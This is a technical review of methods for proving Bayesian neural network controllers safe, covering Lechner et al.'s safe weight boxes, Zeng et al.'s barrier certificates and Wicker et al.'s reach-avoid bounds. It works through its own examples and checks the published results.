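Lechner and colleagues prove that when the training loss counts misclassified states, every valid invariant has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Their proof assumes that all labels come from initial and unsafe states. With bootstrapping, a valid invariant may leave out a state labeled "safe" and so have a loss above zero. With or without bootstrapping, the theorem does not guarantee that training will find an invariant.

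The first check uses the condition g(x′) < 0, a strict inequality, which MILP solvers don't accept. *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, suggests using g(x′) ≤ −δ instead, for some small δ. Taken literally, this leaves a small gap, because the check misses next states outside the invariant where g lies between −δ and 0. The condition g(x′) ≤ 0 would be sound, since it can only produce extra counterexamples.

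The loop described so far works for a given ε. To find a large box, the method starts with a small ε and tries a bigger one after each success, starting from the last invariant network and its labelled states. The thesis gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and so on as an example schedule. A reported result of 2σ therefore means only that the method did not succeed at the next value it tried in the time allowed.

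### Recalibration

Once the proof is done, the controller must reject any weight draw outside the box and draw again. Lechner and colleagues call this change recalibration. Without it, the proof gives only the bounds m and m^N from the previous section.

Rejecting whole weight vectors quickly becomes impractical as the number of weights grows. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights and a box of ±2σ, each weight has a 95.4% chance of falling in its interval, but the probability that all of them do is only 6 × 10⁻²¹ (own calculation). Lechner points out in the thesis that the controller can instead redraw only the weights that fell outside their intervals. For independent weights, this gives the same distribution and takes about 1,048 single-weight draws on average.

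Recalibration also makes the controller less random. Cutting a Gaussian off at ±2σ reduces its standard deviation by 12%, while cutting it off at ±0.5σ reduces it by 72% (own calculation). A controller recalibrated to the narrower box behaves much like the mean network, and its spread no longer reflects the uncertainty estimated in training. The published boxes vary greatly in how much of the posterior they keep, as the next section shows.

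### Three benchmarks

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three small systems. In the first, an unstable linear system, the controller has to hold two variables near zero:

y′ = y + 0.2u  
x′ = x + 0.3y′ + 0.05u

Here u is the network's output, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. Both variables start within 0.6 of zero, and the state is unsafe once either reaches 1.2 in absolute value. Clipping alone does not make the BNN safe, since holding u at either limit for six steps takes the system from rest at zero into the unsafe region (own calculation).

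The second is an inverted pendulum that starts within π/6 radians of upright and must stay within 0.9. In the third, an agent moves up, down or not at all to avoid an approaching intruder. Unlike in the other tasks, the system doesn't settle towards any fixed state. It is a weak test of safety over long horizons, though, because the intruder comes one unit closer at every step and the danger soon passes.

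Every controller had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. In one version all weights were random, and in the other only the weights from the second layer on were random. The invariant networks had 12 hidden neurons, or 32 for collision avoidance. The table gives the largest ε that each variant of the method verified and the running time in seconds. A dash means that the search failed.

| System and random weights | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and bootstrapping |
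| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, from second layer | – (3 s) | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
| Linear, all | 0.2σ (3 s) | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum, from second layer | – (2 s) | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum, all | – (2 s) | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision, from second layer | – (2 s) | – | 2σ (154 s) |
| Collision, all | – (2 s) | – | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Retraining on counterexamples makes the biggest difference. Without it, the first guess was an invariant in only one of six cases, and the box in that case was very narrow. Bootstrapping was necessary for collision avoidance, and for the pendulum with all weights random it raised the verified ε from 0.2σ to 1.5σ in half the time. With bootstrapping, all six searches succeeded in 40 to 877 seconds, for boxes of 0.5σ to 2σ.

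The smaller differences are less reliable. Lechner and colleagues write that they trained two policies "for each benchmark-ablation pair", which suggests that the columns compare different controllers. The table also doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

Two of the benchmark definitions in the paper's supplement cannot be right as printed. In the collision task, the initial and unsafe states both have the intruder at distance 5, and the two sets overlap, so no safe invariant could exist. In the pendulum equation, the gravity term lacks the time-step factor. Without it, gravity changes the speed by 4.9 in a single step from an angle of π/6 (own calculation), although a speed of 2 already counts as unsafe. These are presumably misprints. Lechner and colleagues have published their code, which is a better starting point than the equations for reproducing the results.

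### How far the proof reaches

The experiments also use a simplified pendulum, in which 2θ/π replaces sin θ to keep the dynamics piecewise linear for the solver. This is smaller than sin θ at every angle between upright and horizontal, so gravity is too weak by 27 to 36% over the permitted angles. With the missing time-step factor restored, the motor at full torque can overcome this weakened gravity at every permitted angle, but with the true sine it could do so only up to about 0.69 radians (own calculation). The proof therefore doesn't show that the controllers are safe on a real pendulum, though they may well be. To cover the true system, the solver would have to allow any gravity between two piecewise-linear curves that enclose the sine.

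The systems have no environmental noise either. Adding bounded noise would be a modest extension. The third property of an invariant would have to hold for every permitted noise value as well as every weight vector, and if the noise enters linearly, the solver only needs an extra bounded variable. Gaussian noise is harder because it is unbounded, which usually makes sure safety unattainable even for a fixed controller. Lechner (2022) listed a random policy in a random system as future work in *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, a talk on this research.

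The search for an invariant can fail even when the box is safe. The 12 neurons of an invariant network may be too few to represent the boundary of any invariant, training may miss an invariant that exists, or the solver may be too slow. The published algorithm returns "Unsafe" when its time runs out, but this result means only that it found no proof of safety. The counterexamples don't prove that the box is unsafe either, because each one shows a fault in the candidate set, not in the controller.

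Such a failure does not necessarily mean that the box is unsafe. For the linear system with all weights random, Lechner and colleagues verified no box larger than 0.5σ. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) later verified a box of 2.3σ for the published controller, using a different, continuous-time method.

Proving that a box is unsafe requires finding an unsafe run. In the one-weight example, a box with ε = 0.9 contains w = 0.1, and eight draws of 0.1 in a row take x from 0.5 to 1.07. Lechner and colleagues leave a systematic search for such runs to future work.

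Scale is the most serious practical limit. The pendulum's first check involves the controller's 16 hidden neurons and two copies of the invariant network, one for the current state and one for the next. Together they have 40 neurons, which can be active or inactive in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, patterns (own calculation). Solvers rule out most of these patterns without examining them one by one, but each added neuron doubles the number of patterns. Akinwande and colleagues cite the poor scaling of MILP encodings as a reason to base closed-loop verification on bound propagation instead.

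### Exploring inside the box

A verified box can also keep a controller safe while it is still learning. Lechner and colleagues sketch a reinforcement learning algorithm that starts from a safe but mediocre policy. Each round first finds a safe ε for the current policy. The agent then gathers experience with weights drawn from the box, so its actions vary but every run is safe. A gradient step moves the means of the weights towards higher reward. If any mean leaves the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge.

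The new mean network is safe because it lies in the old box. But a new box around the new means may extend beyond the old one, so the algorithm has to verify again in every round. At the speeds in the table, verifying a network with 16 hidden neurons over 1,000 rounds would take between 11 hours and 10 days (own calculation). Keeping all draws and updates inside a single box for many rounds would require no further proof, but the policy could never improve beyond the best weights in that box.

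None of the published experiments tries this algorithm. The solver needs the exact equations of the system, and someone who has those could usually let the agent explore in simulation, where accidents do no harm. Safe exploration is most valuable when the equations are uncertain, but then the proof would have to cover that uncertainty too.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, have developed the single-box version much further outside the field of control. They look for a box of weights in which every network keeps a required accuracy on an old task, and move any later update back into it. They give each weight an interval of its own width and use gradient-based optimization to make the box as large as possible. The largest boxes were not the most useful, because the optimization tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the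 output while leaving weights that the next task needed almost frozen. They therefore save several boxes from earlier in the optimization and use whichever suits the new task. Judging a controller's box by size alone could lead to the same problem.

Their method uses interval bound propagation, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once but gives looser bounds as networks get deeper. For a ResNet18 image classifier, they trained only the last layer on the later tasks. The guarantee concerns average accuracy on a distribution of data. A closed-loop version would have to require an invariant instead, which is much harder to check at every optimization step.

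### Later work on the same idea

Zeng and colleagues seem to be the only group to have extended these safe weight sets for BNN controllers in a closed loop. They replace the single box with a union of many small boxes and the invariant network with a polynomial. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extended the method for such controllers or refuted any of the published boxes.

Parts of the method are also used for networks with fixed weights. Li and colleagues use the same loop of training, searching for counterexamples and retraining, but they train a controller together with its safety certificate. Their verifier's linear bounds are differentiable, so training can also favor controllers that are easy to verify. Lechner and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that building verification into training might help their method scale. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues use a tool called ModelStar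 to pass ranges of weights through a network and check whether hardware faults that disturb the weights could change its outputs. They analyze the network alone, without a system for it to control.

Another option is to change the weights of an unsafe controller instead of restricting its draws. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) takes a trained controller that fails verification and looks for a modification that passes. This is difficult in a closed loop because the action that needs correcting may come several steps before the violation. Its method, ReachECO, computes the states the system can reach and uses them to derive constraints on the controller's future behavior. For a BNN, one could repair the mean network this way and then look for a box around it. Recalibration alone cannot help if the mean network is unsafe, because every box W_ε contains it.

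## Proofs that cover more of the weight distribution

For the linear system with all weights random, the box that Lechner and colleagues verified extends only half a standard deviation either side of each weight's mean. That interval holds 38.29% of a Gaussian's probability mass, so with 97 independent weights the mass of the box is 0.3829⁹⁷, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹. Zeng and colleagues report the same figure.

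The count of 97 is an inference. Two state variables feeding 16 neurons would normally need 65 weights and biases, but the number rises to 97 if the positive and negative parts of each variable are separate inputs. The same assumption reproduces the published masses for the other two systems (own calculation).

Widening the boxes only postpones this collapse, and adding more boxes of the same size does not prevent it. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) that the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

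### A band of safe actions

Zeng and colleagues split the proof into two phases, the first almost entirely about the system and the second only about the network. Their systems run in continuous time, so the state x follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of x.

The first phase simulates runs under the mean network, samples states along them, and fits a polynomial p(x) to the network's actions by least squares. It then searches for the largest γ for which the system is safe whenever the action stays between p(x) − γ and p(x) + γ. Zeng and colleagues call this band a safe control set.

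The proof of safety is a barrier certificate, a technique from Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every initial state.
- B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B increases as the system moves, for every action in the band.

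A run starts where B is at least zero. It could reach an unsafe state only if B fell below zero, which the third property rules out. This argument doesn't require computing which states the system can reach.

A continuous-time system similar to the earlier one-weight example shows how this works (the figures are this report's own). Let ẋ = 0.2x + u, where |x| is at most 0.5 at the start and the state is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1. The mean controller is u = −x, so p(x) = −x fits it exactly. The function B(x) = 0.64 − x² is zero at x = ±0.8. If the action is −x + d, B changes at the rate 1.6x² − 2xd. This rate is positive at x = ±0.8 as long as |d| < 0.64, so any γ below 0.64 gives a safe band. Moving the zeros of B outwards towards ±1 raises this limit towards 0.8.

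### Finding the certificate with sums of squares

For complicated polynomials, checking such inequalities directly is hard. The sum-of-squares relaxation replaces "this polynomial is never negative" with the stronger condition "this polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials", which numerical solvers handle much better. Extra terms restrict an inequality to the states where it has to hold. In the example, the third property follows from

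1.6x² − 2xd + 0.8(0.64 − x²) − 1.25(γ² − d²) = 0.8(x − 1.25d)² + 0.512 − 1.25γ²

The right-hand side is positive for every γ below 0.64. On the left, the third term is zero where B is zero, and the last term cannot raise the total when |d| ≤ γ. So when both conditions hold, the sum of the first two terms, which is the rate of change of B, must be positive.

In general, the solver has to find B, γ and the multipliers (here 0.8 and 1.25) together. The problem is non-convex because some of these unknowns multiply each other, and a certificate may exist without being a sum of squares. The band the solver returns is therefore safe but may be narrower than the widest possible one. The method also requires the system to be polynomial or to have a polynomial enclosure.

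### Collecting boxes of weights

In the second phase, Zeng and colleagues draw up to 5,000 weight vectors from the posterior. They build a box around each one and check whether every network in the box keeps its action inside the band for every state in the system's domain. The safe weight set is the union of the boxes that pass.

To run the check, they divide the domain into small cells and bound the largest gap between p and any network in the box at the centre of each cell. They then add a bound on how much this gap can grow between the centre and a corner, which they get from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance. The box passes if the total is at most γ in every cell. Because the check compares the networks with p directly, a poor polynomial fit uses up part of the band but cannot make the proof invalid.

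In the example, the network u = −wx differs from p by (1 − w)x. On a domain from −1 to 1, with γ just under 0.8, the band includes weights between 0.2 and 1.8, almost exactly the box found earlier for the discrete-time version. Weights above 1.8 are also safe in continuous time, since they push x towards zero faster, but they fall outside the band.

The probability mass covered also depends on the size of the domain. On a domain from −2 to 2, the same band would allow only weights between 0.6 and 1.4, which reduces the mass from 0.95 to 0.68. This loss is unnecessary because the barrier argument requires the action to lie in the band only where B is zero.

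Zeng and colleagues say the main obstacle to efficiency is dividing the state space into cells. With ten cells per state variable, two variables produce 100 cells and seven produce ten million, and the method may have to go through them for each of thousands of boxes.

### Results on the shared benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues applied the method to the BNN controllers that Lechner and colleagues had published. In the table, the central box is the part of the new safe weight set that surrounds the posterior mean.

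| System and random weights | Earlier box | Its mass | Central box | Its mass | Mass of all boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, from second layer | 2σ | 0.45 | 2.0σ | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear, all | 0.5σ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2.3σ | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum, from second layer | 2σ | 0.45 | 2.4σ | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum, all | 1.5σ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4σ | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Collision, from second layer | 2σ | 0.09 | 3.4σ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
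| Collision, all | 1.5σ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.0σ | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The central boxes alone are a large improvement wherever all weights are random, but the settings are not quite equivalent because the earlier proofs concern systems that move in discrete steps. A discrete step can take the state from positive B to negative B without passing through zero, so a continuous-time certificate does not prove the discrete system safe. In the one-weight example, w = 3 is harmless in continuous time, but in the discrete version it multiplies x by −1.8 at every step.

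Zeng and colleagues also tested six nonlinear systems with two to seven state variables, including a simple car, a bicycle and a molecular network from a slime mould. They trained each BNN to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by optimization. The safe weight sets have a reported mass of 0.95 to 0.98, and the central boxes reach 2.6σ to 3.0σ, with a mass of 0.54 to 0.84. Every network has a single hidden layer of 16 units, which gives 65 to 145 weights (own calculation). The results therefore show that the method can handle larger systems, but the experiments didn't include larger networks.

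Their definition of safety covers a run only while the state stays inside the domain. A run that leaves the domain could then reach an unsafe state without contradicting the proof. Also requiring B to be negative along the edge of the domain would close this gap.

### How far to trust the masses

The masses of the central boxes mostly agree with their widths, but those of the unions are harder to check. For the linear system with all weights random, if the boxes around random draws were as wide as the central one (±2.3σ), their average mass would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, because in 97 dimensions nearly every draw has some weights far from the mean. Even without overlaps, 5,000 of these boxes would add only about 0.12 to the central box's 0.12 (own calculation). To reach the reported 0.90, the sampled boxes would have to be wider than the central one, but the band is built around the mean network and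 should have the most room there. The same calculation shows no such discrepancy for the six nonlinear systems.

A known programming error could produce an inflated figure of this kind. Zeng and colleagues base the step that removes overlaps between boxes on the work of Wicker and colleagues, whose 2020 algorithm correctly adds up the masses of separate boxes. Batten and colleagues found that the code released with that work instead combines the intervals for each weight across all boxes and then multiplies the results. Suppose two weights have mean zero, and one box covers the draws where both are negative while another covers those where both are positive. The true mass is 0.5, but the code would return 1 because the combined intervals for each weight cover every value. It is not known whether Zeng and colleagues used this code.

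An error of this kind would exaggerate how much of the posterior the boxes cover, but would not make any box unsafe. The 0.90 coverage figure in particular needs recomputing before anyone relies on it.

Batten and colleagues also build the boxes in a better way. Their algorithm starts with a small box around each sample and enlarges it until bound propagation can no longer verify it. A second version uses the network's gradient to find harmless directions and lets the box grow further in them. They tested both versions on image classifiers, to verify how much of the posterior keeps an image's label unchanged under small disturbances. For a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, the average verified mass rose from 26.0% with fixed boxes to 56.9%, and to 58.4% with the gradient, for the same number of bound-propagation runs. The second phase of Zeng and colleagues' method addresses the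 same kind of question about a network, so it could use these boxes too.

### What a small mass costs

If the reported mass is right, the linear system is safe with probability at least 0.90 when the controller keeps its original posterior and draws its weights once per run. By contrast, a mass of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ guarantees practically nothing.

A small mass matters much less after recalibration. Sampling from a single box is still easy, since redrawing weights one at a time takes only about 253 draws for the ±0.5σ box (own calculation). With a union of boxes, the controller has to draw a complete weight vector and check whether any box contains it, because weights that are each acceptable in some box may not all lie in the same box. If the mass is 0.82 or more, one or two draws are usually enough.

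Recalibrating to ±0.5σ removes 72% of each weight's standard deviation, and with it most of the posterior's uncertainty. The box's probability mass is a poor measure of this loss because it shrinks with every weight added to the network, whereas the share of the standard deviation kept depends only on the box's width. The ±1.5σ box for the pendulum has a mass below one in a million, yet each weight keeps 74% of its standard deviation. In the central box for the linear system, which has a mass of 0.12, each weight keeps 93% (own calculations). For a recalibrated controller, widening the box from 0.5σ to 2.3σ therefore restores far more uncertainty than raising the mass from 0.12 to 0.90 with extra boxes.

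### Weights that change during a run

Zeng and colleagues let the weights vary during a run, but only continuously, so that the differential equation has a unique solution. This allows a controller to keep one draw of the weights for the whole run, but not to redraw them. The condition also limits the benefit of having many boxes. If the boxes are disjoint, the weights cannot move between them without leaving the safe weight set, so they stay in the box where they began.

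The barrier argument does not need this restriction. Suppose the weights jump only finitely many times in any finite time, and the network reads the state continuously between jumps. The state does not jump, so B would have to reach zero before it could become negative. When B reaches zero, whichever weights the controller has drawn produce an action inside the band, and B increases at once. The proof therefore holds even if the weights jump from one box to another.

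A more general theory for such cases describes the system by a differential inclusion, in which the rate of change may be any member of a set. Here, the set contains the rates that the actions in the band can produce. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022) prove in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* that such a system is robustly safe exactly when a barrier certificate exists, even if different runs can start from the same state.

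A digital controller creates a harder problem, because it usually holds each action until it next reads the state. The band moves with the state, so an action that was inside the band when the controller chose it can end up outside. In the example, w = 1.75 passes the continuous-time check. From x = 0.5 it gives an action of −0.875, and holding that action for two seconds takes x to −1.41, well into the unsafe region (own calculation).

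A safety margin solves this if the controller reads the state often enough. The second phase can narrow the band by the largest possible change in p between two readings. In the example, p changes by at most 0.1 between readings taken 0.05 seconds apart. Reducing γ from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore makes the proof valid for held actions, and the mass of the permitted weights falls from 0.95 to 0.92 (own calculation). The controller can then redraw its weights at every reading.

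### Related work since 2025

*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) looks for a single barrier that works for every parameter value in a set with posterior probability 1 − η. Finding one shows that the system is safe with at least that probability. The parameters describe the physical system rather than the controller, and they stay fixed during a run, so the guarantee corresponds to the one for a controller whose weights are drawn once per run.

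*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a box of policy weights and keeps all later training inside it. In the paper's grid worlds, every policy in the box gives its highest score to a safe action in any state where some action could lead straight into danger. The guarantee does not cover policies that sample their actions. The method also has no posterior over the weights, so the box cannot be assigned a probability mass.

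Work on barrier certificates has shifted from polynomials to neural networks. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most of these methods rely heavily on general-purpose constraint solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks.

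## Computed lower bounds that integrate over the weights

The bound m^N from a safe weight set of mass m counts only the runs in which every draw lands in the set. Wicker and colleagues use more of the posterior by computing a bound one step at a time, working backwards from the goal. For each region of states, they identify weights that lead to states from which the system is likely to reach the goal safely. This gives a sound lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. They introduced the method in 2021, extended it in 2023 and published the journal version in 2024.

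In these studies, the BNN models the system and the controller is deterministic, but the same mathematics applies to a BNN controller after one substitution.

### The backward recursion

The next state is

x′ = f_w(x, π(x)) + v

where f_w is the model with weights w, redrawn at every step, and v is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in each of the n state variables. Let G be the goal region, S the safe states outside it and N the horizon. The value function V_k(x) is the probability of reaching G by step N without first leaving S, given that the system is in state x at step k. It is 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states. For x in S, V_N(x) = 0 and at earlier steps

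V_k(x) = E_{w,v}[ V_{k+1}(f_w(x, π(x)) + v) ]

Here too x is continuous, and the average over the weights has no closed form. Wicker and colleagues therefore divide the state space into cells and compute, for each cell q, a number K_k(q) that is a lower bound on V_k(x) for every x in q.

At the end of the run, K_N is 1 for goal cells and 0 for all others. For earlier steps, the method cuts the range of probabilities at levels 0 = v₀ < v₁ < … < v_p = 1. For a cell in S, it then computes

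K_k(q) = ηⁿ Σᵢ v_{i−1} · mass(Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the set of weights that send every state in q to cells where K_{k+1} lies between v_{i−1} and vᵢ whenever the noise in each variable is within ±ε. The noise in one variable is within ±ε with probability η, so the noise in all n variables is within ±ε with probability ηⁿ. Wicker and colleagues use η = 0.99, which makes ε about 2.6σ.

An induction from the last step shows that K never exceeds V. The calculation ignores noise outside ±ε, assumes the worst noise inside it, ignores all weights outside the sets Hᵢ, and gives the remaining weights only the lower end of their level. Each of these simplifications can only lower the result. (The formula in the 2023 paper for choosing the best controller has vᵢ where this one has v_{i−1}. That would use the upper end of each level and is presumably a misprint.)

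To find Hᵢ, the algorithm samples weights from the posterior and puts a box around each sample. It passes the cell, the action and the box through the network using bound propagation, adds the noise range, and looks up the lowest value of K_{k+1} among the cells the result touches. If that value is high enough, it accepts the box. It then removes overlaps between the accepted boxes and adds up their masses. A posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs no boxes, because each stored sample is a fixed network and the mass of a set is the share of samples in it. In that case, the bound holds for draws from the stored samples.

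### A two-cell example

Let the goal be the interval from −1 to 1, cell A the states from 1 to 2, and cell B the states from 2 to 4. Everything else is unsafe. The model is x′ = wx + v, where w is Gaussian with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise stays within ±0.1 with probability 0.99. The run lasts two steps. (The example is invented, and its figures here and below are this report's own calculations.)

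With one step left, every state in A reaches the goal if 2w + 0.1 ≤ 1, which means w ≤ 0.45. These weights have a mass of 0.691, so K₁(A) = 0.99 × 0.691 = 0.685. For B the condition is 4w + 0.1 ≤ 1, or w ≤ 0.225, which gives K₁(B) = 0.040.

With two steps left, the system can go from B to the goal by way of A. Weights up to 0.475 send all of B into A or the goal, where the value is at least 0.685, and these weights have a mass of 0.773. With a single level at 0.685, the bound is

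K₀(B) = 0.99 × 0.685 × 0.773 = 0.524

The hardest starting point in B is x = 4, where the true reach-avoid probability is about 0.93, so the bound is correct but far too low.

### When the BNN is the controller

Now suppose that the physics f is known and the controller π_w is the BNN. Replacing f_w(x, π(x)) with f(x, π_w(x)) gives

V_k(x) = E_{w,v}[ V_{k+1}(f(x, π_w(x)) + v) ]

for x in S, and the same replacement in the definition of Hᵢ gives the matching bound K. The proof still works because it needs only weights and noise that are fresh at every step. The two-cell example even keeps its numbers. The system x′ = 1.4x + u + v with the controller u = −wx multiplies the state by 1.4 − w at each step. If w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, this multiplier has the same distribution as before.

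A BNN controller is easier to verify than a BNN model in that an inaccurate posterior doesn't invalidate the proof. Without environmental noise, the factor ηⁿ also disappears.

Bound propagation becomes harder, though, because the state now enters twice, once through the physics and once through the controller. In the example, with weights between 0.925 and 1.2 and no noise, the highest next state from cell B is 4 × 0.475 = 1.9. Plain interval arithmetic bounds 1.4x and wx separately, which gives an upper bound of 5.6 − 1.85 = 3.75. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe reduces this overestimate by passing linear bounds through the controller and physics together, but it treats the network's weights as constants. For a BNN, the weights would have to be inputs with their own ranges.

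### A bound for one draw per run

If the controller keeps its weights for the whole run, the recursion no longer applies, because it averages over the weights afresh at each step. Let r(x, w) be the reach-avoid probability from x with the weights fixed at w. For any collection of weight boxes B₁, …, B_J that do not overlap,

E_w[ r(x, w) ] ≥ Σⱼ mass(Bⱼ) · min_{w∈Bⱼ} r(x, w)

Without environmental noise, r is either 0 or 1, so the task is to find weight boxes in which r is always 1. The computation starts with the cell X₀ and one weight box. At each step, bound propagation computes a range X_{t+1} that contains f(x, π_w(x)) for every x in X_t and every w in the box. The box passes if some range X_T, with T ≤ N, lies entirely in the goal and no earlier range contains an unsafe state. The bound is the total mass of the boxes that pass.

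Gaussian noise widens every range by ε and multiplies a box's contribution by η^{nT}. The mass itself counts only once, however long the run.

In the two-cell example, a box of multipliers from 0 to 0.462 passes the check. From x = 4, the state is at most 1.95 after one step and at most 1 after two. The box has a probability mass of 0.732, and accounting for two steps of noise lowers the bound to 0.718. The true probability is about 0.84. Redrawing the multiplier at every step is safer here, with a true probability of 0.93, but its bound is only 0.524, so comparing the two bounds would wrongly suggest that keeping the draw is safer.

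The one-draw bound is tighter in this example because the state is never rounded up to a whole cell between steps, but errors accumulate in the ranges over a long horizon. Plain intervals also don't capture the fact that the weights stay the same, so the bounds must cover runs in which the weights change within the box. A verifier could avoid this by expressing its bounds on the state as functions of w. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents a tool that combines Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error range, with linear bound propagation. The tool preserves linear dependencies between quantities and runs in batches on graphics processors. It could be a starting point if the weights were added as constant state variables. No published study appears to have computed this reach-avoid bound for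 a BNN controller.

### What the experiments found

In the 2023 study, a point mass moves in a plane towards a goal. Its state has two position and two velocity variables, and the controller sets a force in each direction. Layout v1 has one obstacle between start and goal, v2 adds two more that block off one side, and Zigzag has five interleaving triangles. The main model is a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

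Wicker and colleagues first learned a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding progress towards the goal and penalizing closeness to obstacles. They then synthesized a second policy by trying 100 actions in each cell at each step and keeping the action with the highest certified bound. The table gives the share of 500 simulated runs that succeeded, the average bound over all cells, and the share of cells with a bound above zero.

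| Layout and policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1, learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| v1, synthesized | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| v2, learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| v2, synthesized | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag, learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag, synthesized | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

Synthesis raises the average bound by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. (The paper's introduction gives a factor of eight to nine, which doesn't match its table.) Simulated success rises too, so synthesis improves the policy's performance as well as the bound. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the reward used in learning, which penalizes passing through an obstacle but doesn't forbid it.

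On layout v1, they repeated the experiment with variational inference. For the learned policies, the average bound was 0.399 with the variational posterior and 0.212 with the Hamiltonian one. The variational model's uncertainty was five to ten times smaller, and variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty, so the higher bound may partly reflect overconfidence and does not make the model safer. After synthesis, the bounds were close, at 0.762 for the variational posterior and 0.789 for the Hamiltonian one.

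Another experiment varied the depth of the BNN, with 12 neurons per layer, over half of the v1 state space. The average bound was 0.811 with one layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Much of this decrease came from using too few weight samples, since taking more raised the three-layer average to 0.867, with 1.5 times the running time.

Certifying a policy over 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores, and synthesis took eight hours. The policy table for v1 has 30,625 cells (35 × 35 × 5 × 5). If the certification used the same grid, it made about 1.5 million cell evaluations, at a little over one core-second each. Certifying movement in three dimensions at the same resolution would require 175 times as many cells and take about 44 days (own calculations).

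For larger systems, Wicker and colleagues certify only a single step, such as not moving away from the goal. They did this for a simulated 25-dimensional car in 2021. In 2023 they did it in 48 dimensions, and the lower bound was still about 0.5.

### Why simulated and certified values differ

Only part of the gap between 0.789 and 0.212 on layout v1 comes from looseness in the bound. The certified figure averages over all cells, including those from which the goal is hard or impossible to reach, while the paper's plots show simulated runs from the task's usual starting point. It is also unclear whether the simulations ran on the BNN, as the text describes, or in the real environment, as a figure caption says of the synthesized policies. A bound for the BNN does not apply to the real environment if the model is wrong.

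The 2021 paper has a fairer comparison, because Wicker and colleagues averaged the bound over the cells where their simulated runs started, all of which were close to the goal. For a point mass without obstacles, 0.738 of the runs succeeded and the average bound was 0.444. For a car on the zigzag course the figures were 1.00 and 0.786, and for a hovercraft 1.00 and 0.668. Synthesized policies reduced the gap between the success rate and the average bound from 0.21–0.33 to 0.03–0.15. However, on a course with one obstacle, the bound was zero in the region directly behind the obstacle, although sampled runs from there reached the goal.

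The two-cell example has such a gap, with a bound of 0.524 and a true value of 0.93. Counting each weight at the lowest value it can lead to, instead of using a single level, raises the bound only to 0.546. Infinitely narrow cells would raise it to about 0.81, so most of the loss comes from treating every state in a cell as the worst one. The remaining 0.12 comes from the noise, which the method assumes does as much harm as possible within ±ε and always causes failure beyond it.

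Smaller cells can worsen the bound if the levels are badly chosen. The simplest form of the published algorithm has one level above zero, set to the highest value of K_{k+1} near the current cell. Suppose "near" means within 0.7 and cell A is split at 1.5. The lower half of A now has a value of 0.967, which becomes the level. Only 31% of the weight mass sends all of B below 1.5, so the bound for B falls from 0.524 to 0.30. Using more levels avoids this, as does counting every box at its own lowest value, which gives 0.62 with the split cell.

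The noise factor ηⁿ multiplies the bound once for every step before the goal, so the loss it causes grows with time. With four state variables, the factor is 0.99⁴, or 0.961. Even if every weight is perfect, the bound cannot exceed 0.67 for a cell ten steps from the goal, or 0.13 for one that needs all 50 steps (own calculation). Setting η to 0.9999 would avoid most of this loss, raising the limit at 50 steps to 0.98, but would make the noise range about 50% wider.

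Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile with η = 0.99. For the synthesized policy on v1, dividing the average bound by the share of certified cells gives an average of 0.976 over those cells. No cell outside the goal can exceed 0.961, so goal cells would have to make up at least 40% of the certified cells, or about a third of the whole state space. The hovercraft's average of 0.971 after synthesis is hard to explain for the same reason. Perhaps the experiments used a higher η, which would be harmless if ε was widened to match. If the code left the factor out, the reported bounds are too high. The appendix gives settings such as the time step and friction but doesn't resolve this. Wicker and colleagues have published their code, which could be checked.

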